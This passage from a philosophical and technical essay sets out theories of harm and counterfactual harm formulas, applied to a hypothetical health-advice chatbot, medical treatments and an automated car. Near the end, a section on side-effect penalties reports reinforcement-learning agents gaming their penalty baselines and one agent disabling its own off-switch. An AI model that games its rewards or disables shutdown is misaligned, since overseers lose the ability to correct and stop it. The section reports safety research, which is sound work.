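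Someone can reject the comparative premise without accepting all of Harman's verdicts. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser considers accounts on which harming someone means standing in an appropriate relation to a harm they suffer. These accounts can explain how people who choose a risky energy policy harm those later exposed to its radiation. Hanser asks whether such accounts can also show that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving that child when they could have conceived another. In earlier work, he said that a mother in this position is not responsible for the circumstances that cause the defect. Harman replies that you still have a reason not to act if something outside your control will make your act cause suffering.

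### Falling from a height

Unruh describes a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent, so she is not in a bad state, but the drug seems to have harmed her. Rabenberg describes a genius who has average intelligence after a brain injury. If a chatbot's bad advice caused such a loss, a count of people in bad states would omit it.

Shiffrin accepts this kind of verdict when the loss is money. She thinks a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm, and she is troubled that a theory might class every redistribution of undeserved wealth as harmful. Rabenberg replies that redistribution may well do harm and still be justified. The genius is a better test because her loss is large. Shiffrin might be able to count that loss as a harm, since she allows that a severe loss can be one if it puts someone in circumstances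 foreign to their expectations and sense of themselves. But the genius still seems to have suffered harm even if, as Rabenberg imagines, the injury also gives her average desires, so that nothing in her new life clashes with her will.

The opposite difficulty arises when someone improves but remains badly off. Suppose a patient is 10 units below the threshold for health and a doctor brings her up to 5 below. Harman concedes that the patient is still in a harmed state but denies that the doctor put her in it, since he only kept her out of a worse one. Rabenberg replies with the case of a magician who replaces a man's torn-off arm with a mediocre one that aches when he raises it. Having a mediocre arm is a new, bad state that the magician caused, so on Harman's view he harmed the man. This is hard to believe, although Harman could treat the case like the surgery, as a harm justified by the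 removal of a greater one.

Death poses a different problem because, on the usual view, a dead person isn't in any state, good or bad. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* therefore uses painless killing as a counterexample to the view that harming someone means causing them to be in an intrinsically bad state. Harman's list includes death, so it correctly counts painless killing as harm, but it doesn't explain why. She also says that a healthy life has a normal human length. This explains why dying at 40 is bad, but it doesn't seem to cover the painless killing of a healthy 95-year-old woman.

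Shiffrin suggests that a person's life may extend beyond their bodily existence, so that they can suffer harm after they have died. Alternatively, death might be a special case, as the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks. Rabenberg points out that most theories of harm have this problem, and he is willing to say that death can be very bad for someone without harming them. Someone scoring medical advice can't use that approach, because they have to count deaths as harms.

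### Where the line comes from

Every version of the account needs a way to distinguish bad states from other states. Beyond giving a list, Harman says that a state is bad if it is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of one's species. That looks like a comparison, and Harman considers an objector who thinks a state can be bad for a person only by being worse for them than something else. If the objector is right, any threshold for bad states depends on a baseline.

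She replies that even if the objector is right about badness, the point of comparison can be a healthy body rather than what would have happened otherwise. This concedes a lot to the objector, and "non-comparative" may be the wrong name for the resulting standard. But the standard is still absolute in the sense that matters for a harm score, because a healthy body remains the point of comparison when a rival product disappears or a second gunman turns up.

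The norm also needs a defence. If normal health for an old person includes aching joints, then the aches may not be harms on Harman's test. Shiffrin counts ordinary pains and diseases as harms even if everyone gets them, so some critics think she counts too many things as harms. Medical facts alone don't justify either choice. The 0.4 cut-off in Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's benchmark needs a similar defence, because a jury's ratings can show which answers reach 0.4 but not why harm becomes critical at that score.

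Shiffrin replies that comparative theorists may themselves rely on hidden premises. To avoid counting the billionaire's lost thousand dollars as a harm, they might say that a loss is a harm only if it takes a person below some minimum level of overall welfare. But then the billionaire's broken leg would not be a harm either, as long as she remained above the minimum. They could set separate minimums for health and money, but Shiffrin suspects that they would do so by judging which conditions are bad in themselves. She seems right, because a comparative theory can avoid thresholds only by counting every loss as a harm, however trivial.

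### Harm as something that happens

Rabenberg thinks the case of the mediocre arm shows that we can't tell whether someone has suffered harm by looking only at their state. We also need to know something about how they came to be in it. "Bob was harmed on his way to the store" describes something that happened to Bob, while "Bob was sad on his way to the store" describes the state he was in.

Hanser builds his theory of harm on this idea. As Rabenberg describes it, to suffer a harm on Hanser's account is to undergo an event, which in the basic case is the loss of some amount of a basic good, such as sight or intelligence. The professor therefore suffers harm although she is still clever. Hanser also counts being prevented from gaining a basic good as a derivative harm, along with longer chains of prevention, such as stopping someone who would have stopped an injury. Rabenberg objects that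 this counts too many harms. If someone stops a bodyguard who would have prevented a broken arm, on Hanser's account the victim suffers both the break and the loss of protection, though it is more natural to say that the victim suffered one harm with a complicated cause.

Thomson replied to Hanser by defending a theory based on states, in which Y harms A if Y causes A to be in one state and, by the same means, prevents A from being in another that would have been better in some way. In her example, a villain throws acid in a man's eyes, and a bystander neutralises it before it blinds him, leaving the man with dim vision. Both caused the dim vision, but only the villain harmed him, because only the villain, by throwing the acid, prevented him from having good vision. Thomson's objections also led Hanser to concede that death is a special case, because it is hard to see how someone can lose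 the powers of life and still exist to have lost them.

Rabenberg's counterexample to Thomson involves a dying patient with a paralysed little finger. One pill would leave her permanently unable to walk but with a painless finger. The other would cure her, except that the finger would hurt slightly when she moved it. At her request, a friend gives her the second pill. He has prevented a state that is better in one way, so Thomson's theory implies that he harmed her, which seems wrong.

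### Accepting two tests

Unruh thinks it is a mistake to look for a single test of harm. The case of the professor shows that someone can suffer harm without being badly off. The case of a person born with a painful condition, who has never been better off, shows that someone can suffer harm without becoming worse off. In the final version of her hybrid account, a person suffers harm if they are in a state of ill-being (below a neutral level of welfare) or if their well-being is lower than it was before.

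An obvious objection to Unruh's account is that it joins two theories with an "or". Unruh replies that both kinds of harm adversely affect the person's actual welfare. Someone who merely misses a benefit has the same actual welfare as before and is worse off only compared with an imagined alternative. Unruh therefore accepts that if Ann stops Bob from buying what would have been the winning lottery ticket, Bob has suffered no harm, though Ann may still have acted badly.

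Under the hybrid account a single state can be both a harm and a benefit. If a potion reduces Cinderella's toothache without ending it, she is in a harmed state because her tooth still hurts and in a benefited state because it hurts less. Unruh warns against adding the two together. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Ann has lost 10 and has 5 left, so simple addition gives

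−10 + 5 = −5

and she comes out as badly harmed as Bob, although she is doing well and he is not. A harm score based on the hybrid account would therefore need two figures, one for how badly off people are and one for how far they have fallen.

Rabenberg also uses two tests, but he combines them differently. He counts every worsening as a harm, but counts a prevented benefit as a harm only if the prevention leaves the person badly off in the same respect. For example, turning up the heating harms Bob if it makes his cold last another day, but if Bob is healthy and the heat stops a pill from making him astonishingly fit, it doesn't harm him, at least as far as his health is concerned.

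Rabenberg's tests are useful for sorting an AI system's omissions. They count it as harm if a chatbot's silence keeps a sick patient from a test that would have led to a cure, but not if it keeps a healthy runner from a better training plan. Unruh's account better handles the case of a person born in pain whom nobody could have helped. Rabenberg's tests seem to miss this case because the person has neither become worse off nor missed a benefit.

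### Causing a harmful state

A theory of harmed states also needs an account of who or what did the harm. The usual proposal is that harming someone means causing them to be in a harmful state. *What Is Harming? (2021)* defends this causal account and treats well-being as what harm affects. Several versions of the account differ on what makes a state harmful, and *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives a counterexample to each.

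| What makes the state harmful | Case | Implausible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is bad in itself | A killer gives the victim a painless death | No harm |
| It is worse than the person's earlier state | A mother drugs her recovering son, so he stays as ill as he was | No harm |
| The person would be better off out of it | Batman gives Robin very good golf clubs, but would otherwise have given him better ones | Harm |

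A stranger case counts against the last version. Batman is ill, and a hundred fans are queuing to cure him, though only one of them can give him a pill. Each of the first 99 has a pill that would make him moderately well off. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would make him slightly better off than the others would. The first fan gives Batman her pill. If she hadn't, the second fan would have given him an equally good one. But if Batman had not ended up moderately well off, it would probably have been because he got the strawberry pill. The first fan has therefore caused a state that he would be better off not being in, so the theory implies that she harmed him by curing him.

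Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) conclude in *Causal Accounts of Harming* that the causal account avoids several counterexamples to the counterfactual account but faces close variants of others. Only the first row of the table applies to a purely non-comparative theory. The other two versions reintroduce a comparison in defining a harmful state, so they unsurprisingly face the same problems as comparative accounts.

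*A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes that an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being, and does not analyse "adversely affects" any further. The proposal gives sensible verdicts in all these cases because people can judge them without a theory. It helps less in a disputed case, where two scorers may disagree about whether the event adversely affected someone's well-being.

### The 30 injured users

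On the non-comparative account, all 30 of the health assistant's injured users suffer harm. This includes the 25 who would have been injured anyway, because their injuries are as serious as those of the other five. The number stays at 30 even if the phone line closes or a better rival appears.

The assistant didn't necessarily harm all 30. If it correctly told a woman to go to hospital and she had a stroke on the way, she suffered harm but the assistant didn't cause it. If it told a man with chest pain to rest, and he would have rested anyway, its advice may still have been a cause of his heart attack, just as Jim caused the broken arm. Someone has to review the 25 cases individually to decide which to attribute to the assistant, rather than attribute all or none of them by default.

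The account also does not support the health authority's tolerable rate of 10 injuries per 10,000 users. That rate is how many badly off people the authority will tolerate in a population, whereas the threshold in a theory of harm determines whether a given person is badly off. Someone could accept Harman's whole list of bad states and still think that the right figure was 5 or 40.

The count of 30 also doesn't settle whether to deploy the assistant, because more people would be in the same sort of bad state with the phone line or with no service. Shiffrin keeps comparisons out of the definition of harm but says they are particularly relevant when someone has to choose between options that inflict harm or confer benefits. A non-comparative theorist can therefore prefer the assistant to no service, because 30 people would be in a bad state instead of 80, and still hold that those 30 have suffered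 harm.

In Harman's surgery case, the surgeon harms a patient to save that same patient from something worse. The case does not directly justify deploying the assistant, which prevents more injuries than it causes, because the five users who took bad advice are not among the 55 who were spared. A defender of the assistant could say that using it was a good bet for everyone, because it cut each user's chance of serious injury. The five might accept that and still ask why the company had replaced a safer version.

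## Formulas that compute harm against a default

Computer scientists have proposed formulas for harm that include a way to work out what would have happened to particular people. This is needed to tell which of the health assistant's 30 injured users would have stayed well without it. Anyone using these formulas must state the baseline, called the default.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that shows how its value depends on its causes. Some causes are background factors that the model doesn't explain. Once their values are fixed, the equations determine every other value.

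For the man with chest pain, a simple model might have one background factor, whether the blockage in his artery is minor or serious. He goes to hospital only if the chatbot tells him to, and he avoids heart damage if he goes to hospital or if the blockage is minor. Suppose we want to know what would have happened with better advice. He rested and suffered heart damage, so the blockage must have been serious. We then replace the chatbot's advice with "go to hospital", keep the rest of the model the same, and recalculate. In the new result, he goes to hospital and avoids the damage.

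Often the evidence fits several values of the background factors, so the model gives each value a probability, and the answer is a probability too. But once the background factors are fixed, the equations allow only one result. Wingårdh's objection that there is often no fact about how someone would have fared can't arise inside such a model, because whoever wrote the equations has assumed there is one.

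### Harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson use these models in *Counterfactual harm* to put numbers on the counterfactual comparative account. The scorer chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment, and a utility function that measures how well off the person is. Then

Harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility), given the observed facts

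The "max" replaces negative values with zero, so cases where the default would have been worse don't offset cases where it would have been better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. An action's expected harm is the average harm over all its possible outcomes.

Richens and colleagues prove that these quantities are related as follows:

Expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

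If the action leaves someone better off than the default would have, the difference is all benefit, and if it leaves them worse off, the difference is all harm. With no service as the default, the health assistant spared 55 people and injured five, a net benefit of 50. Sparing 80 and injuring 30 would give the same net benefit, so maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer either result.

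Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but they say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

The model has three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover unaided, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, and would have died untreated as well. Treatment 1 therefore has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered unaided, namely those who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is

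0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The expected benefits are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2. Each treatment therefore raises survival by 0.3, as the theorem requires.

### Giving harm extra weight

To make a decision-maker averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility:

Adjusted utility = utility − λ × harm

λ is the degree of harm aversion. At λ = 0 the decision-maker maximises expected utility, and at λ = 1 they accept one extra unit of harm only if it brings at least two extra units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores higher than treatment 2 for any positive λ. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so a doctor should still give it unless λ is above 3.

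Harm aversion can lead to different choices from ordinary risk aversion. Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a trade that earns a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, because the penalty also covers market swings that would have happened anyway. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant chooses the certain $10 once λ, the strength of its harm aversion, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so mild harm aversion gives Alice little protection.

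Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. For almost any such objective, the environment can change so that maximising the objective can lead to an action that does more expected harm than an alternative with at least as much expected utility. They prove this by constructing environments where every action succeeds as often as before but different people survive. The objective ranks the actions the same way in all these environments, even though the less harmful action differs. For example, a system that human raters had trained to avoid treatment 2 would still avoid it if it later became the less harmful option. The theorem doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

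Their practical test uses published data from trials of the drug aripiprazole in patients with schizoaffective disorder. It applies a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the daily dose, with no drug as the default. Maximising the average improvement gives a dose of 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowers it to 17.3 mg. A doctor who chose a dose somewhat below the usual optimum could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement.

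This trade-off depends on the model, which defines harm as a patient's symptoms ending up worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects don't count. The calculation also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same at every dose and therefore cancels out. No trial can check this directly, because no patient takes two different doses at the same time.

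### A default level and a cause

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a level of utility as the default instead of an action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The usual test of causation, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it, fails in cases of preemption. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, developed by Halpern, that lets the scorer hold other variables at their actual values while changing the action. In Bradley's example of the heart attack and the cannonball, the cannonball did not kill Batman, so the scorer holds that fixed and removes the heart attack. Batman then survives, so the heart attack caused his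 death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

The test's result is less direct for the woman struck by two bullets at once. Both bullets actually hit her, so holding either one fixed still leaves her dead. The two shots together count as the cause, and each is part of it, which is close to Hanna's view. The excuse about the rival chatbot fails for a simpler reason, which is that the first chatbot could have told the man with chest pain to go to hospital, and he would have been better off.

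Richens and colleagues handle preemption by counting only some of the causal routes from an action to its outcome. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them, they leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. They admit that the equations don't determine when to leave out a route. In one example, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The equations are the same in both cases, but they think only the theft harmed Bob in the sense that matters. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who can freely choose which routes to count can tailor the result.

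Halpern's test also faces a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, in which an officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer didn't. If the scorer holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. That seems wrong, because the officer could not have saved him. It is hard to see how Beckers and colleagues could avoid this verdict without losing their verdict on the heart attack, since both depend on holding fixed that a threat never took effect.

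### Measuring the shortfall

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give the definition a size. If u is the person's actual utility, u′ their utility under an alternative that passes the causal test, and d the default level, then

Harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

If several alternatives pass the test, the scorer uses the one that gives the largest harm.

In one example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and a 20% tip is customary. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.20. The restaurant accepts tips only in cash.

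| Cash Alice has | Tip she leaves | Lower of the default and her best alternative | Harm to the waiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $5 | $5 | Nothing better available | 0 |
| $30 | $5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| $30 | $20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A $5 tip scores no harm when it is all Alice has, but it scores a harm of 0.15 when she could have left $20, so this part of the formula is comparative. The last row reflects an absolute standard. Alice could have made the waiter better off by leaving another $10, but that alternative doesn't affect the score because he is already at the default level.

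The default plays the same role as Unruh's threshold T, but she counts a shortfall from either the baseline or the threshold as harm, while Beckers and colleagues require both shortfalls, along with a cause. They keep the comparison because a level alone would misclassify cases where nobody can reach it. If surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves her below the level of good health, but it would be odd to say that it harmed her. Without the level, every missed present would count as a harm. If Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, his utility without them is the default, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them.

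Changing the default can reverse a decision. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 99% chance of curing her completely and a 1% chance of killing her. With a default of 1, the medication has a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.01, so minimising harm favours surgery. With a default of 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.005, so minimising harm favours medication. Beckers and colleagues find the lower default reasonable for a patient who has got used to the medication, because she can keep a good enough outcome without risking a bad one. But at that default, minimising harm would rule out surgery even if the chance of death were one in a million, because the benefit of a complete cure isn't counted. Beckers and colleagues define benefit separately, with its own default, and a sensible doctor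 would have to consider it too.

Richens and colleagues object that a fixed default can hide a harm that someone else has compensated for. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some of his money by hacking his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, so if the default is $1, the theft scores as no harm. To count the whole theft, the scorer would have to set the default at $1 plus whatever Alice stole, but it is hard to justify the claim that Bob was entitled to expect that much.

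### The car and the barrier

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead. The automated car's rules allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so it swerves into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured him much more severely. Bob's utility is 0.5 if he hits the fence, 0 if he hits the other car, and 1 if he escapes unhurt.

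Suppose the car's only options were to swerve or to carry on. It did not hit the stationary car, and Halpern's test lets the scorer hold that fact fixed. Bob would then have been unhurt without the swerve. With a default of 1, the swerve harmed him, and the quantitative formula gives a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Richens and colleagues' definition, with carrying on as the default, gives the swerve a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5.

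Holding the collision fixed at "did not happen" while the car drives straight at the obstacle may seem perverse. Beckers and colleagues partly answer this objection by distinguishing harm from *strict* harm, which an action does only if the alternative would not in fact have turned out worse. Driving on would have turned out worse, so the swerve did no strict harm, and the manufacturer can say that it harmed Bob but was justified.

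Bob has a different complaint. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered into the oncoming lane and back again, avoiding both the fence and the stationary car. If he is right, the model should include this third option, and compared with it the swerve did him strict harm. The definition shows that he and the manufacturer disagree about whether he is as good a driver as he thinks and whether the manufacturer should have included an alert among the options, but it can't resolve either question.

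### The two treatments again

Beckers and colleagues also rescore the two treatments, taking being cured as the default and comparing each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, even among patients whom the disease would have killed, so it harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, but four-fifths of them would have survived with treatment 2, so it harms 16% of patients (0.2 × 0.8). The same reasoning extends to giving no treatment.

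| Option | Deaths per 100 patients | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, on the definition of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues argue that no treatment is a poor default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody, and a doctor would have to prefer no treatment to treatment 2. The conclusion about the doctor follows only if the doctor minimises harm and ignores benefit. As calculated above, the adjusted utility proposed by Richens and colleagues favours treatment 2 over no treatment unless λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues add that any action does no harm compared with itself, and that calling an action the default doesn't mean approving of it.

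Richens and colleagues find the 16% figure misleading. When a drug fails to help a patient whom another drug would have saved, people usually call it less effective for that patient. They call it harmful if the patient would have been better off taking nothing. This seems right for a drug leaflet, but less so for a doctor who could have found out which drug the patient needed. Richens and colleagues accept that a doctor with that knowledge may have a duty to choose the best option.

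There is also a practical difference in computing time. Checking every alternative, and every set of variables the scorer could hold fixed, probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to need only a few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even their model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses.

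### What a trial cannot show

The figure of 10% for treatment 2 depends on an assumption that no trial of the treatment could confirm. A trial can show that half of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, but not how many of the patients who died after treatment would have lived without it, because nobody is both treated and untreated. Statisticians call this an identification problem, since more than one answer fits the data, however large the trial.

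If we know only these survival rates and that an allergy causes the deaths among treated patients, we can't tell how many patients were harmed, because that number depends on who has the allergy.

| Who is allergic | Killed by the treatment, would have lived | Saved by the treatment | Survivors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Robust and other patients equally | 10 | 40 | 80 |
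| Only robust people | 20 | 50 | 80 |

All three rows give the same trial results. Richens and colleagues get 10% because their model treats allergy and robustness as independent. Likewise, the injury rates with the health assistant and with no service could be the same whether the assistant injured nobody who would otherwise have stayed well or 30 such people per 10,000. Someone would have to read the users' conversations and medical records to justify the figure of five.

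When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data, which is cautious because the true harm can't be greater. But the survival rates alone are consistent with a harm of up to 20% for treatment 1 as well, so the two treatments tie again. To tell them apart, a doctor needs to know something about how they work, for example that treatment 1 either cures patients or leaves the disease to take its course. Combining trial data with records from ordinary practice can also narrow the range of possible harm.

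### The statisticians' objection

Some statisticians think that decisions shouldn't depend on such quantities. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm. They mainly criticize the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wants treatment decisions to take account of the outcome a patient would have had under the treatment they didn't get. Dawid and Senn object to giving weight to an outcome that nobody can observe. They defend the standard rule of treating patients if treatment raises the average chance of recovery.

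Mueller and Pearl take "first do no harm" to mean that the probability of harming a patient should count more than the probability of benefiting one. In an expanded version of their paper from 2026, Beckers and colleagues show that the standard rule is the special case in which λ, the extra weight given to harm, is zero. The dispute is partly about ethics, because someone who knew exactly which patients each treatment would kill would still have to choose λ.

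Sarvet and Stensrud point out in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight (a positive λ) will in general lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 saves 85% of patients and kills 15%. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. With λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, while treatment 1 scores 0.8. The harm-averse doctor therefore chooses treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred die than would have died with the improved treatment 2.

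A defender can say that a death caused by a doctor is worse than one caused by the disease, as many people believe. But patients who don't know whether they are allergic have a better chance of surviving with the improved treatment, and most of them would presumably choose it. The defence is stronger when the people who might be harmed have not agreed to the risk or have little to gain from taking it.

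The two sides disagree less often than this example suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer Mueller and Pearl with a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm. They conclude that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". An allergy test shows how the two sides could agree. Treatment 2 kills all allergic patients, whereas half would survive untreated and 80% would survive with treatment 1. Average survival within that group is enough to rule out treatment 2, without asking what would have happened to any individual. With the test, a doctor could give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else, and 96% would survive, which would do much more good than settling the value of λ.

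*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the counterfactual approach by deriving it from axioms about rational preference. It concludes that people can give weight to what would have happened and still decide coherently, and that statisticians shouldn't prescribe people's preferences. This answers the charge of incoherence, but Dawid and Senn can still object that a doctor who uses the approach is relying on a guess, because a doctor with coherent preferences may still not know how many patients a drug has killed who would otherwise have lived.

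The same gap in the evidence limits what outsiders can learn about an AI system. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) reports a proof that when a system chooses actions using an internal model of the world, an observer can't infer from its behaviour alone how harmful its decisions are according to that model. In one example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of its treatments, and two internal models fit everything it has done. If patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would treat them under one model but not the other. A hospital can't rely on such a system's past record to know which patients it would treat, and would have to examine its internal model or test it on patients taking both drugs.

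## Choosing what to compare with

Every formula that measures harm against a baseline requires someone to choose the baseline. A descriptive baseline is what was, would have been or usually is the case. A normative baseline is what other people owed the affected person, even if nobody would have provided it.

The health-advice assistant has baselines of both kinds. Suppose 40 of every 10,000 users had a serious injury in the year before they signed up. Without the assistant, 60% of them would have called the phone line and the rest would have sought no help, so their injury rate would have been

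0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62

Most people in the country call the phone line, so the usual rate is 50. But the company promised its users that no new version would be less safe than the last one, so it had to keep the rate at 20 or lower.

At 30 injuries, the assistant does better than all three descriptive baselines and worse than the company promised. More accurate data would probably not change this, because any rate between 21 and 39 gives the same four verdicts. A company that knew only that its rate was in that range could determine the verdict by choosing the baseline before anyone counted the injuries.

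The old version's rate of 20 describes past performance, and it became a normative baseline only because of the promise. A normative baseline can also turn into an absolute standard. If the company owes patients advice as good as a competent nurse's, a scorer has to work out how patients would have fared with the nurse. But if it owes them a rate of at most 10 regardless of what else is available, the scorer only has to check whether the rate is above 10.

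### Three baselines for an agent's side effects

Computer scientists faced the same choice when they tried to stop software agents from doing needless damage. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent will walk through any vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty:

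Total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

A larger β makes the agent more cautious. The deviation measures change in the world rather than loss of welfare, so it is only a rough stand-in for harm. But a reward-maximising agent will exploit a badly chosen baseline, which makes the baseline's flaws easy to see.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. If s′ₜ is the baseline at step t, then

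s′ₜ = s₀

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that comparing the world with its starting state can penalise an agent for the moving hands of a clock. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But it takes the sushi off the belt, because it would be penalised if the customer ate it, which would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

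A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted:

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾

The number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The baseline causes trouble when the agent's task is to rescue a vase that will otherwise break at the end of a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties.

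Turner and colleagues' solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only:

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline and tested all three. The results below use one of their measures of deviation, which is roughly how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state of the world.

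| Baseline | Formula | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | No | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | Yes | No |
| Inaction at each step | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | Yes | Yes |

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the comparison shows no damage. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The remedy is to simulate what follows from the action and from inaction, with the agent doing nothing afterward in either case, and compare the later outcomes. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its own off-switch because it looked only one step ahead.

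Krakovna and colleagues also describe a car on a winding road that would crash if at any moment the agent driving it did nothing. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the car crashes in the baseline anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they found this hard to define without reference to the task. Doing nothing is a poor baseline when somebody is relying on the agent to act, as when an assistant is halfway through telling a parent how to help a choking child.

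These experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used small grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues considered their exact measure impractical for anything more complex and did not claim to have solved the problem of side effects. Still, the work shows that a descriptive baseline can rest on assumptions about what people want. As Turner and colleagues explain, designers who use the starting state as the baseline assume that the world began in a good arrangement. Those who use inaction from the start assume that events already under way would produce a good arrangement, and those who use inaction at each step assume that people and other processes will keep adjusting things as the agent acts. In the sushi restaurant, the first assumption is false because a customer is waiting to eat.

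### Worse off than before

A penalty based on the starting state penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline that avoids this problem by adding a causal condition, under which an event harms someone if and only if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. A doctor who slows an incurable disease does no harm on this account, because the disease causes the decline.

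Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, also argues that people suffer harm only if they become worse off than they were before. He discusses an American case in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. This is overdetermination, as with the two bullets, but Perry thinks each fire did harm because it was a cause of the loss.

Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, objects to the historical account with a case in which I push you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. The push left you worse off than you were a moment earlier, yet it saved your life. A defender can answer that the push harmed you only in one respect, which is the kind of harm the account defines. This answer is good but limited, because to explain why the push was good for you overall, the defender has to make a counterfactual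 comparison with being hit by the car.

Cases like the stolen arthritis cure, where someone loses something they were about to get, are still a problem for the historical baseline. Feinberg imagined a woman who is kidnapped and misses a beauty pageant where she would have won a million dollars. He thought she was no worse off than before the kidnapping. Perry replies that she was worse off, because she had the option to enter the pageant and lost it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot harms a patient if it talks him into cancelling a doctor's appointment. Perry very tentatively extends the idea to someone who prevents a sick person from recovering, because the body had a natural potential to heal. He admits that this extension is risky, and it is, since almost any missed benefit can be described as a lost potential.

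### Worse off than one was owed

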